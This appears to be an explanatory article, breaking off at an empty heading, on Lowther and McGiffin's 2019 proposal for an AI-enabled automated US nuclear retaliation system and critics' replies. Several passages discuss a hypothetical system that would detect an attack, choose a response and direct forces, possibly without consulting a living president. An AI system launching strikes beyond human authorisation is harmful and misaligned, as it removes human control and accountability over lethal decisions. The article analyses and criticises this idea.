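# The 2019 US proposal for an AI-enabled automated nuclear retaliation system and its reception

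## How the United States would detect and answer a nuclear attack

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence with Air Force ties, published "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" in the online magazine *War on the Rocks*. They argued that Russia and China were modernising their missiles, which left American leaders less and less time to respond to an attack, and that the United States might have to build an automated response system based on artificial intelligence (AI). "Dead Hand" is the popular name of a Soviet system for retaliating even after an enemy had killed the country's leaders. The article drew sharp criticism and some partial agreement. The Pentagon's AI chief publicly rejected the idea, and Lowther and McGiffin restated it in 2024.

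Their proposal concerned nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, people, procedures and communication links through which a president learns of an attack and orders nuclear forces to act. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a short briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Nobody designed them as a whole. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes a patchwork that grew programme by programme and last had a significant upgrade in the 1980s.

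The network must meet what planners call the "always/never" requirement. If the president orders a launch, the crews must always be able to carry it out, whatever the conditions. Without that order, no weapon may ever launch or detonate, by accident or otherwise. These demands are in tension because most measures that make a launch harder to stop also make a mistaken one harder to stop.

### From sensor to launch order

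Lowther and McGiffin divide a nuclear response into detecting the attack, deciding on an answer and directing the forces. The satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System detect the intense heat of a missile's engines within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars then find the missile in the middle part of its flight and track it. According to Cortino and Murphy, the main warning radars are in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom.

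*Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear matters, calls for evidence of an attack from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, because a fault or natural event that misleads one is unlikely to mislead the other in the same way. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, links this guidance to the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

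The Department of Defense splits the work that follows into four stages:

- Surveillance: sensors around the world detect and report missiles, aircraft and events in space.
- Correlation: staff combine those reports with intelligence about anything that might be hostile.
- Warning: officers watch automated displays and hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to check that the data are valid.
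- Assessment: the commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States runs jointly with Canada, judges how likely it is that an attack on North America is under way.

Machines already do much of this work, especially in the first three stages. The fourth depends on sensor data and the commander's judgment of whether that data is reliable.

NORAD's assessment goes to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff over an emergency conference line. Hays describes a series of such conferences. In the first ones, participants weigh the warning data. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, a missile attack conference follows, in which commanders confirm the details and set out the possible responses. In the last conference, participants oversee the sending of orders.

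Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, this authority comes from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, and neither Congress nor military leaders need to agree to the order or can overrule it. Officers must obey legal orders. They could question whether a strike was necessary, proportionate and aimed at lawful targets, but the Service thinks this would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command.

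A military aide who stays close to the president carries a briefcase called the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can choose one or, if there is time, ask for an alternative from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear forces. To prove their identity, the president reads out codes from a card known as the "biscuit". Long-range missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and detection, conferences and the transmission of orders would use up part of that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and choose.

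The direct step starts when the Pentagon's command centre and STRATCOM turn the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order. They send it by several routes at once, including satellites, ordinary radio and relay aircraft. Submarines can receive it under water by very low frequency radio. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must act before anything launches. Most American weapons also have electronic locks that open only with an authorised code.

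This arrangement has separated the people who judge the warning from those who carry out the launch. During the Cold War, NORAD led the first task and Strategic Air Command, STRATCOM's predecessor, carried out the second. According to Hays, this was meant to reduce the risk of an automatic or accidental launch. A single machine that both recognised an attack and issued the launch order would end that separation.

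### Launching at once or waiting

A president warned of incoming missiles can fire before they land, which is called launch under attack, or retaliate afterwards with whatever has survived, which strategists call a second strike. Hays instead calls firing on confirmed warning "launch on tactical warning" and reserves "launch under attack" for a response after the first detonations.

The choice between launching immediately and waiting matters more for some weapons than for others. The United States keeps its intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in fixed silos across the Midwest. They offer the fastest response, but many may be destroyed if the president waits, and they cannot be recalled after launch. Bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and turn back if the president reconsiders. Submarines hide at sea and are the most likely of the three to survive a first strike, but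 they are harder to reach with an order during a nuclear war.

Pressure to decide within minutes therefore comes mainly from the silos and the command network, parts of which an attack might destroy. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts believe launch under attack was the main option in the Cold War and that the government designed the command system to permit it. Other analysts want to give up the option. They note that the United States received several false warnings during that period, and that a president who had launched in response to any of them within the 30-minute window would have started a nuclear war. Defenders of the option reply that a president does not have to use it. They also doubt that any president would read ambiguous data as an all-out Russian attack, and they think an enemy is easier to deter if the United States can respond either promptly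 or later.

Official policy allows a president either to launch under attack or to wait. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that American forces remain ready to launch within minutes but that a president may "ride out" an attack. Dumbacher also writes that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch under attack. Hays adds that the government is deliberately vague about which response it would choose, so that an enemy cannot plan around it.

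On this evidence, losing a few minutes, or even the silos, would not by itself leave the United States unable to retaliate, because the submarines would remain. But a submarine crew needs an order to launch, so someone with the authority to give it must still be alive, and the message must reach the crew.

### Decapitation and the thin line

A decapitation strike aims to kill the leaders who can order retaliation, or to cut them off from their forces. Blair (2014), a former US missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, held that both superpowers were so vulnerable to decapitation during the Cold War that neither could risk riding out an attack before retaliating. The United States had the bunker-busting Titan II missile for such a strike. If Blair was right, presidents had much less freedom to choose between launching early and waiting than it seemed in theory, because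 a president who waited might have had no working command system left.

The same fear shaped much of the American network. The United States built command centres inside Raven Rock Mountain in Pennsylvania and Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. From the 1960s, Strategic Air Command kept a command aircraft in the air around the clock, a mission called "Looking Glass". Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, ran unannounced evacuation drills at the White House in the late 1970s that exposed clear weaknesses in the plans for getting leaders out. Hays still considers it a problem that so many important sites are clustered around Washington and Colorado Springs, where one coordinated attack could damage several of them.

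The Pentagon divides nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) into two layers. The thick line is the full network that the military uses in peacetime and in a developing crisis. The thin line is a smaller set of links that must keep working during and after a nuclear attack, so that the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and certain commanders can still reach one another and the forces.

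Aircraft provide much of the backup for command centres on the ground. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, can serve as a flying headquarters for the president. The Department of Defense keeps one ready to take off within minutes and varies its location. The smaller E-6B can stand in for STRATCOM's operations centre. It also relays orders to bombers and missile crews, and to submarines through a long trailing antenna. If the underground launch centres are out of action, its crew can launch the Minuteman III missiles in American silos.

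The plan for who gives the order if the president is dead is partly secret. Hays writes that if the command centres on the ground fail, a general or admiral aboard the airborne command post can direct nuclear operations, under classified procedures for passing authority down. Britain's prime minister writes sealed "letters of last resort" that tell submarine captains what to do if all contact with the government ends, but Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar. As far as outsiders can tell, the United States plans to survive decapitation by handing authority to surviving officers, so the plan depends on those officers staying alive and being able to communicate with the forces. The aircraft need runways and refuelling, and General John Hyten, a former head of STRATCOM, called the warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets".

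### Perimeter and the American precedents

The Soviet Union faced the same danger and built Perimeter, the system behind the name Dead Hand. Much of what Western readers know about it comes from Valery Yarynych, a retired colonel and one of its designers. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, interviewed him for the magazine *Wired*. By this account Perimeter lay half dormant in normal times. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a page on a radio hobbyists' wiki, reproduces the conditions from the article:

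1. A high official had to switch the system on, which would happen only in a crisis.
2. Once on, it checked a network of seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs that a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil.
3. If the signs were there, it checked for a working link to the war room of the Soviet General Staff. If a link remained, and some time passed without further signs of attack (probably between 15 minutes and an hour), the system shut down, on the assumption that officials who could order a counterattack were still alive.
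4. If the link was dead, authority to launch passed at once to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

People would have made the final decision. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, wrote in its summary of Thompson that a single man with a launch button would decide. A 2012 opinion piece in West Hawaii Today, by a writer who knew Yarynych, says Yarynych visited the buried concrete spheres in the early 1980s and mentions a handful of duty officers. The officer or officers would have sent the order through Perimeter's signal rockets, which were to broadcast launch commands by radio to the nuclear missiles if other communications had failed.

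Accounts differ on how automatic Dead Hand was. RAND, an American research organisation, describes it as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, one of the replies to Lowther and McGiffin, maintain that humans were always to be fully involved, and that the machine only gathered changes in the Soviet command system and presented them to the person in charge. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a duty officer could still carry out a launch without national leaders. It is unclear how much that officer could have known, or how far the officer could have refused. In Yarynych's account, the machine had already determined that the country was under attack and its leadership gone before anyone in the bunker had a decision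 to make, and a crew sealed underground would have had little means of checking.

Perimeter also solved a different problem from the one Lowther and McGiffin raised, which was how a president could choose a response before the missiles land. It waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and then for a loss of contact with the General Staff. Such a system allows retaliation even if an attack kills the country's leaders, so it may also relieve them of the need to fire on an uncertain warning.

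No publicly known American system has combined detection, decision and launch, although the United States automated parts of this work early on. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), which the Air Force began in the early 1950s, was one of the first computer networks. It linked warning radars to the centres that directed fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles to intercept Soviet bombers. SAGE had no part in deciding whether to retaliate or in ordering a retaliatory strike.

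The Emergency Rocket Communications System, which dates from 1961, came closer to Perimeter. It put a radio transmitter on top of an ICBM to broadcast launch codes to American forces if leaders could not send them any other way. It covered only the direct step, with no sensors for recognising an attack and no rule for choosing an answer. According to Reiner and Wehsener, fear of accidents kept the United States from developing it into anything like a dead hand.

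The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, a Pentagon research project from the last years of the Cold War, applied the AI of its day to choosing targets. The government had been asking for more flexible strike options since at least 1980, when a presidential directive called for them, but revising war plans by hand took a long time. The project's software was meant to help planners revise them quickly during a war. It did not judge whether an attack was under way, and people still made the decision to fire.

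## What Lowther and McGiffin proposed in August 2019

American Cold War systems each automated one part of a nuclear response, and people still chose whether to fire. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) suggested that a single AI system might have to handle the whole response. They wrote that the United States "may need to develop something that might seem unfathomable", an automated system with "predetermined response decisions" that could detect an attack, decide on an answer and direct the forces before time ran out. They acknowledged that their proposal would remind readers of *Dr. Strangelove*, *WarGames* and the *Terminator* films, and added that what those films had imagined "is quickly becoming reality".

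### The authors

Both men had worked on nuclear forces and taught the subject to Air Force personnel. In August 2019 Lowther was director of research and education at the Louisiana Tech Research Institute, a non-profit that connects Louisiana Tech University with the Department of Defense. He taught deterrence strategy, the history of NC3 and attack assessment in Air Force courses. He had begun his career in the Navy and held several federal posts in nuclear strategy and policy. According to his current West Point faculty page, he was also the founding director of the School of Advanced Nuclear Deterrence Studies at Kirtland Air Force Base.

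McGiffin was an associate dean in the Air Force Institute of Technology's school for strategic forces and taught deterrence theory part-time at Missouri State University. He had retired from the Air Force as a colonel after more than 26 years, 17 of them in nuclear work, and had worked in the system he wanted to change. According to his official biography, the Air Force Institute of Technology's *Curtis D. McGiffin*, he flew as a navigator on two airborne command posts, the Looking Glass aircraft and the E-4B. He later became the first chief of the Joint Staff's division for national and nuclear command, control and communications, and he ran the Louisiana Tech institute before he joined the Air Force's.

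The Louisiana Tech institute developed NC3 courses with Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and silo missiles, and with the Air Force NC3 Center (Green, *New NC3 courses strengthen the U.S. nuclear enterprise*). In an October 2019 reply to critics, *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) wrote that designing courses for the centre had led him and McGiffin to doubt that the existing network, even after its planned modernisation, would give leaders enough time.

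According to a note under the article, the views are Lowther and McGiffin's alone and do not represent the Department of Defense or either university. Air University, the Air Force's centre for professional education, reprinted the text with the same disclaimer.

### Why they thought time was running out

Lowther and McGiffin treat deterrence as a matter of belief. In their account, an adversary holds back as long as it believes that a surprise attack cannot destroy the United States, that it cannot prevent retaliation, and that it cannot stop American leaders from commanding their nuclear forces. This belief "begins with an assured ability to detect, decide, and direct a second strike". If Russian or Chinese planners came to think that a president could not complete those steps in time, a first strike might look worth the risk. They argue that the psychology of deterrence has stayed the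 same, but that the shrinking time for these steps is changing the calculation of risk and reward.

Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that shrinking warning time is an old problem. Soviet bombers in the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. Each time, the United States adapted, with satellites, underwater detection and communication, and over-the-horizon radar, and its officials remained confident that leaders could still act. Lowther and McGiffin think adapting will be harder this time because Russia has concentrated on weapons that are difficult to detect, such as the Kaliber-M and Kh-102 cruise missiles, the Poseidon underwater drone and the Avangard hypersonic glide vehicle.

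Lowther and McGiffin's most dramatic figure is for hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly under power all the way to the target at Mach 5 (five times the speed of sound) and at up to 100,000 feet. They quote Rich Moore, an engineer at RAND, who said that there might be six minutes between launch and impact. Detecting the missile and sending the orders would take up some of that time, so a president would have less than six minutes to think. Lowther and McGiffin concede that these missiles were still in development.

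Hypersonic glide vehicles are launched on top of an ICBM and then glide at close to Mach 20. They can manoeuvre around defences and, according to Lowther and McGiffin, hide their intended target until the last few seconds. The article also quotes Richard Speier, another RAND researcher, who said that the United States had no effective defence against hypersonic weapons because its defences are designed for ballistic objects. Speier's remark is about shooting the weapons down, not detecting them in time to respond.

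Lowther and McGiffin list low-observable cruise missiles, which were already in service, among the threats to decision time. Most land-attack cruise missiles fly slower than sound, but the president's time to decide begins only when a sensor detects the missile. A missile that flies for two hours and appears on radar five minutes from its target leaves five minutes. Cruise missiles can fly low, use hills as cover and take roundabout routes, and an attacker can launch them from aircraft, ships, submarines or trucks so that they arrive together from several directions. Lowther and McGiffin cite an Air Force intelligence report on the Club-K, a Russian launcher that looks like an ordinary shipping container.

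Lowther and McGiffin write of a second strike, but a president willing to wait for one would have much longer than a few minutes to decide, provided that enough weapons survive and orders can still reach them. They answer that the command network may not survive. They think an enemy could use the new cruise missiles as "precursor attack weapons" to knock out important parts of NC3 before the main attack arrives. Planners expect the thin line, the reduced network for use after an attack, to keep working, but Lowther and McGiffin suspect that this expectation rests on outdated assumptions. If they are right, a president who waited could lose the means of giving any order, and could count only on the few minutes before impact.

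This is the strongest form of the argument, but it depends on an adversary ready to gamble and on claims about the missiles and the network that other analysts dispute. Lowther and McGiffin tell policymakers to expect unpredictable behaviour, and point out that neither American intelligence agencies nor Washington's experts foresaw the Russian invasion of Crimea.

### The first three options

Lowther and McGiffin then describe ways out of the dilemma. They call the first three "primary options" and give drawbacks for each.

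One option is to build forces that could survive a surprise attack and still retaliate. An enemy would then gain little from speed or stealth, and the president would not have to decide before the missiles land. Lowther and McGiffin warn that many Americans would die in the first strike, that the country's leaders might die too, and that the attack would probably damage both the arsenal and the command network. They also expect this option to disrupt a modernisation plan already priced at $494 billion over ten years. The Air Force intended to put its next ICBM, the Ground Based Strategic Deterrent, into the existing Minuteman silos, whereas this option could involve moving missiles around on roads and railways to make them harder to target. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that there are other ways to achieve the same effect, but they do not discuss American missile submarines, which already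 hide at sea for this purpose.

The United States could also decide to strike first. It would invest in strategic warning, meaning intelligence that an enemy is preparing an attack, as opposed to sensor data showing missiles already in flight. The president would launch once the intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Lowther and McGiffin write that "kill or be killed" would become the motto of the nuclear forces. They call the approach "antithetical to American values", yet they think it may be more acceptable than the destruction of American society. They don't discuss what would happen if the intelligence were wrong, which is surely the most serious objection to the policy.

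The third option, which Lowther and McGiffin call "equivalent danger", is to put Russia and China under the same kind of threat that they pose to the United States. Washington would place ground-launched cruise missiles or intermediate-range ballistic missiles near their borders and coasts, and would put a planned nuclear cruise missile on ships and submarines as well as bombers. Both sides would then have a reason to negotiate, which Lowther and McGiffin believe is how the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty came about. They see two problems. Fear of surprise attack can be destabilising, and if one nuclear power, such as China, refuses to take part, arms control fails and a race for first-strike weapons follows. Until the negotiations succeeded, Russian and Chinese leaders would also have to judge warnings in the same few minutes that Lowther and McGiffin consider too short for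 an American president.

### How the AI option would work

The fourth option takes up much less space. The authors introduce it in three short sentences, the last of which is that an AI-based NC3 system "could overcome the attack-time compression challenge". The fullest description comes earlier in the article, in a passage that begins: "It is easily conceivable that attack-time compression will reorder this process". The new order would be:

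1. The president decides ahead of time how the United States will respond to a given action by an enemy.
2. The AI system detects an attack.
3. It selects the appropriate response from the options that the president has already approved.
4. It directs American forces to carry that response out.

The briefcase that accompanies the president already holds a book of war plans. Today the president picks a plan after hearing what the sensors have found and how the commander of NORAD interprets it. Under the proposal, the president would instead commit to responses in peacetime or early in a crisis, without knowing the particulars of the attack that might trigger them. This would save time now spent on the conferences, the briefing and the president's own deliberation.

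Part of the decision would still have to be made during the attack. Suppose a president had approved one response to a single missile heading for a remote base and a much larger one to an attack on all the silos. The software would have to determine from sensor data which attack was under way. If glide vehicles hide their targets until the last few seconds, as Lowther and McGiffin maintain, this would be hard to do early enough to matter. Software also cannot analyse a missile that no sensor has detected. An AI might find faint signs of a stealthy cruise missile that a human operator would overlook, but the large time savings are in the decide and direct steps, while much of Lowther and McGiffin's evidence concerns weapons that delay detection.

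Lowther and McGiffin stress that their system "would differ significantly from the Russian Perimeter system". They describe Perimeter as a "dead man" switch, a device that acts when the person in charge no longer can. Their system would be "far more" than that because it would choose the response itself, using "its own assessment of the inbound threat". Perimeter, as its designer Yarynych described it, waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and a loss of contact with the General Staff. In *Strangelove redux*, a report on the article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Field (2019) concluded that the American system would not necessarily wait for a detonation before launching. It could also act without asking the president, even if the president was alive and reachable.

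Lowther and McGiffin may have understated how much their proposal differed from Perimeter. Quoting David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, they write that Perimeter became "ultrafast and automated" once Soviet leaders gave the order. Imbrie and Buchanan, in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from their book on AI and war, write that the last step was left to an officer in the bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, agree and call the system semiautonomous. They reserve "automating nuclear weapons use" for a computer that, once someone has turned it on, could launch without further human intervention. The four steps above fit that definition, unless a person could intervene between them. If these accounts of the bunker are right, the American design would have removed a human step that the Soviet designers kept.

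Nobody outside Russia can settle the point. Ryabikhin, a Russian researcher who served in the Soviet Air Force, writes in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019) that Perimeter's characteristics are unknown and that most of what circulates about it is rumour. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that the system existed and was still on duty.

### The DARPA programme and "narrow" AI

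To show how their system might function, Lowther and McGiffin point to Knowledge-directed Artificial Intelligence Reasoning Over Schemas (KAIROS), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. A schema is a stored pattern that helps a person make sense of events. *Generating Actionable Understanding of Real-World Phenomena with AI* (2019), DARPA's announcement of the programme, gives the example of a trip to the grocery store, which involves a buyer, a seller and a payment, and where the cashier scans the items before the customer pays. Anyone who knows this pattern can recognise a purchase from a few scattered details and guess what comes next. DARPA wanted software that would do the same for complicated world events by finding connections in large amounts of text and other media in many languages. The software would first learn a library of schemas from data, then apply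 it to new material.

A nuclear attack would also be a sequence of related events, perhaps unusual submarine movements, then trouble with satellites, then launches. A system with a schema for that sequence might recognise the attack sooner than a staff officer who saw each event separately. Lowther and McGiffin do not give this example, and write only of fusing the "contextual and temporal events" of an attack. Schemas also offered a possible way around a shortage of training examples. DARPA's *KAIROS* page explains that standard machine learning needed far too many hand-labelled examples, and that older systems with hand-written schemas broke down when researchers tried to match them to real-world data at scale.

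KAIROS was still a poor guide to a launch system. Its software was meant to learn schemas from large volumes of data, and there is no record of nuclear missile attacks. Experts could write the schemas themselves, but DARPA had found that this approach did not scale. KAIROS also had a different purpose. DARPA described a "semi-automated" system that would bring events to users' attention and provide "actionable understanding", which a person would then act on. The article repeats much of this vocabulary but ends with "prompt actionable responses". Critics of automated launch worry about the step from understanding to response, which no part of the DARPA programme was meant to take. DARPA has since completed the programme.

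Lowther and McGiffin lean towards a limited kind of AI because there is so little experience of nuclear war to learn from. AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go through repeated play, but no such practice is possible for nuclear war. They conclude that a "fully empowered 'general' artificial intelligence system that learns" may be far harder to design than a "narrow" one that performs "limited analysis and decision-making". On this view, the safer design applies criteria people have set in advance rather than working out its own.

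The contrast with AlphaGo Zero is a little confused. AlphaGo Zero learned, but it was also a narrow system, since it could only play Go. Whether an AI is narrow depends on the range of tasks it can do, not on whether it learns. Lowther and McGiffin seem to want a system whose rules stay fixed. This would avoid the danger of a machine changing its behaviour through experience, but the people who wrote the rules would still have no real nuclear attack to check them against.

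The article's examples of military AI are also modest. Lowther and McGiffin quote Vincent Boulanin, who studies AI in weapons, as saying that machine learning could help nuclear forces by improving early warning, helping analysts compare intelligence, protecting command networks from cyberattack, managing personnel, and strengthening air defence and jamming. None of these uses involves choosing or ordering a nuclear strike.

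### How firmly they proposed it

Much of the later dispute was about whether Lowther and McGiffin had recommended the system. Their central sentences are conditional: the United States "may need" such a system, it "may be necessary", and one "could" be developed. They write that "artificial intelligence is no panacea" and that "its failures are numerous". They also say that respected experts fear AI's designers cannot control what they build, and that nobody should dismiss this fear. In the conclusion they write that whether America builds an AI-based system, takes one of the other options or finds another path "is not our primary concern". Their stated concern is that neither the current modernisation plan nor the proposals for a smaller arsenal deal with the loss of decision time.

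Other features of the article suggest a preference for automation. The title says that America needs a dead hand, and Lowther later confirmed that he and McGiffin had chosen it themselves, to draw readers to a neglected subject. The AI system appears in the third paragraph, well before any alternative, and the section on automation is headed "An Automated Solution". Lowther and McGiffin associate the first three options with mass death, pre-emptive war and an arms race, and introduce the fourth straight after saying that the choices will "almost certainly get worse". They admit that every option carries significant risk, but they never set out the specific ways an automated launch system could go wrong, as they do for the dangers of waiting.

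Field concluded at the time that Lowther and McGiffin "clearly appear to favor" the AI solution. Six years later, Schwartz and Horowitz cited the article as an example of scholars who "advocated" an American Dead Hand. That description fits the article's title and arrangement but somewhat overstates its argument. Lowther and McGiffin firmly recommend that the United States rethink its approach to deterrence, but they stop short of recommending that it build the system.

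The more important hedges concern what the AI would do. In the passage on the reordered process, the AI detects the attack, chooses the response and directs the forces. A few paragraphs later, Lowther and McGiffin write that AI is "perhaps best poised to assist humans" in detecting an attack and in deciding which planned option best fits the criteria, and they no longer mention it directing the forces. They also promise less, writing first that the system "could overcome" the loss of time, and later that it may mitigate the loss "to a small degree" and that a president with six minutes at most still faces "a fundamental problem".

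The article contains two proposals. One is a machine that responds to an attack under orders given in advance. The other is a tool that helps officers and the president work faster. The second is much less alarming and much closer to how the United States already uses computers in its warning network, but it would also do much less for a president who has six minutes to decide. Lowther and McGiffin do not choose between the two, and the article can be quoted in support of either.

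### What they left open

Lowther and McGiffin also do not say how people would control the system or who would switch it on, although this would largely determine how dangerous it was. The Soviet Perimeter system was meant to stay half dormant until a high official activated it in a crisis. An American system meant to counter a surprise attack might have to run all the time, because no crisis would come first to prompt its activation. A permanently active system would have far more chances to mistake something harmless for an attack.

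Lowther and McGiffin also do not say whether anyone could stop the system's response. The president might be able to cancel it in the last minutes, or NORAD's commander might first have to confirm that the warning was real. Either safeguard would use up some of the time the system was supposed to save. Without one, the decision to launch would depend on software alone. It is also unclear whether "direct" means that the system would send an Emergency Action Message to crews or fire the missiles itself. If it sent a message, two people would still have to act before a weapon left a silo or submarine.

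The rules for choosing a response are similarly vague. Lowther and McGiffin write in one place that the president approves the options, and in another that the system applies "criteria designed by programmers". A programmer's decision about how many incoming objects count as a large attack could determine which of the president's plans the United States carried out. Lowther and McGiffin do not say how certain the detection of an attack would have to be, or whether the system would still seek evidence from two kinds of sensor, as is the present practice. They mention Russian threats against American allies but do not say whether an attack on an ally would count, or whether a cruise missile that might be carrying a conventional warhead would.

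Only a sitting president can order a nuclear strike, and under this plan a president would give the order before any attack had occurred. The article does not discuss whether the order would lapse when a new president took office, how often a president would review it, or whether standing instructions to a machine would satisfy the law.

Lowther and McGiffin do not say what the United States would tell Russia and China about the system. Their case rests on what those governments believe, so they would presumably want both countries to know that it existed. Deciding how much to reveal about its rules is harder, because an enemy who knew the exact conditions for a response could look for an attack that fell just short of them, while one who knew nothing might set the system off by accident.

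## How other analysts responded

Lowther and McGiffin published their article on 16 August 2019. Replies began to appear within two weeks, and nearly all were critical. Some writers rejected the idea outright. Others expected AI to enter NC3 whatever happened to the proposal, and wanted to discuss where in the network it belonged, as long as people still decided whether to launch.

### The first reactions

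In a report for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published on 30 August, Field summed up the proposal as giving AI "control over the launch button". Field doubted that a machine would have acted as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when he correctly judged a warning of five American missiles to be false. Field also interviewed Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, who feared that people would trust such a system too readily. Horowitz did not expect the United States to build one, because the government was confident that its forces could retaliate even after an attack. If Horowitz was right, the idea should appeal mainly to people who lack that confidence, and Lowther and McGiffin lack it at least in the case of the command network.

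The following week Motherboard, the technology site of the magazine *Vice*, called the proposal "a terrible idea" and published comments by Peter W. Singer, a senior fellow at the think tank New America. Singer liked some of the article, including its call for more spending on reconnaissance, but thought other parts crossed into "bad science fictionland". The AI system alarmed him, but he objected most to the option of letting the president strike first on strategic warning. He noted that President Donald Trump had recently "pondered nuking hurricanes" and thought it was a bad time to lower the threshold for nuclear use.

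Singer's ranking makes sense if one compares how much evidence each option requires. The AI system would respond to signs that missiles were already in flight. A president acting on strategic warning would have only intelligence that a launch was coming, and if it were wrong, the United States would have started a nuclear war. But the pre-emptive option leaves the decision to the president, whom Singer did not trust. Most other critics treated human judgment as the main safeguard against a mistaken launch.

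Singer praised the reconnaissance in the option he disliked most, pre-emption. Lowther and McGiffin wanted better surveillance to make pre-emption possible, but it could be useful without pre-emption, because better intelligence would also help a president see that no attack was coming.

### O'Brien's case for AI as an aid

The most detailed rejection appeared in *War on the Rocks* itself on 11 September. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019), an analyst and historian of weapons of mass destruction, called an autonomous nuclear command system "a recipe for disaster". He denied that Russia's new missiles had changed the strategic balance and preferred simpler remedies, such as mobile command posts and a presidential aircraft that could refuel in flight.

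O'Brien did not object to AI in general, and began by explaining why intelligence agencies need it. They collect far more than their analysts can read. In 2014 the US Navy was using as little as 5 percent of the data its sensors gathered, and the CIA's inspector general had complained of a similar excess of information in 1966. O'Brien's main example is the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship. In 1962 American intelligence had photographs of it loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, where civilian cargo ships rarely docked, and later photographs of it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect these facts until January 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. During the crisis, American military leaders planned to bomb and invade the island without knowing that the photographs suggested the ship had taken nuclear warheads there.

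With software that linked such reports, they might have known in time. O'Brien adds that reassuring leaders when they are not under attack is as much the purpose of good intelligence as warning them when they are.

O'Brien argues that choosing a nuclear response is different, because leaders trying to control escalation need information about the enemy, reports from their own forces and some idea of the damage at home. Herman Kahn, the Cold War nuclear strategist, compared leaders who lack outside information to a navigator using dead reckoning, who estimates a ship's position from its speed and compass heading. O'Brien expects the information to get worse as a crisis develops, because an enemy will plant false data and attack the sensors and communication links. A president who had fixed the responses before the crisis would have even less information to act on than Kahn's navigator, since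 only the software could make later corrections.

### Whether anyone would be accountable

O'Brien's last argument would hold even if the software worked perfectly. He takes it from a 1970s IBM training document, according to which a computer "can never be held accountable" and so "must never make a management decision". He applies this rule to war, arguing that people fight for human aims and that a person must bear the intense responsibility of choosing to kill for those aims. A machine cannot bear it, so leaders should not delegate the choice to one, "no matter what comes". He says AI should be "a decision-aid, not the decision-maker".

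Under Lowther and McGiffin's plan, the president decides in advance which response will follow which kind of attack. One could therefore reply that the machine only carries out a human order, and that the president who gave it can answer for it.

The reply is partly right, because deciding in advance does not remove responsibility. A British prime minister who writes a letter of last resort is responsible for its instructions, even if the submarine captain opens it after the prime minister's death. O'Brien can hardly deny this, since he suggests that American submarines could also carry such letters.

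But the captain must first conclude that the government is gone, and can still hesitate after reading the letter. In Lowther and McGiffin's plan, software would determine whether an attack had begun, classify it and select the response. If the software was right, the United States would carry out a strike the president had chosen, but if it misclassified a fault as an attack, the country would launch a strike nobody had chosen. The president would still bear some blame for approving the system, much as a landowner who sets a spring gun is responsible for anyone it shoots.

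This blame would be hard to assign. The president who approved the responses might have left office, and other people would have written the software's criteria and tested the sensors. In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, a 2020 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, Johnson asks whether the programmer, the operator, the civilian authorities who gave the order or the commander who fielded the machine would answer for a war crime it committed. Johnson warns against assuming that people shed responsibility when they transfer authority to a machine. If they keep it, many people would be partly responsible for a mistaken strike, though none of them would have judged that particular strike justified.

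Blame after a nuclear war may matter little, because there might be no court or electorate left to assign it. Accountability matters more beforehand, because someone who knows that the choice is theirs has a strong reason to question a warning of attack and may refuse to act on it.

The present system doesn't fully meet this standard either. A president with less than ten minutes relies on other people's reading of the sensors and picks from plans that other people wrote. A president who had weeks to study the options in peacetime might choose more wisely. O'Brien's argument is therefore a weak objection to choosing responses in advance, but a strong one to letting software alone decide when to use them. It does not apply to the more modest tool that Lowther and McGiffin also describe.

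### Accepting the problem but not the remedy

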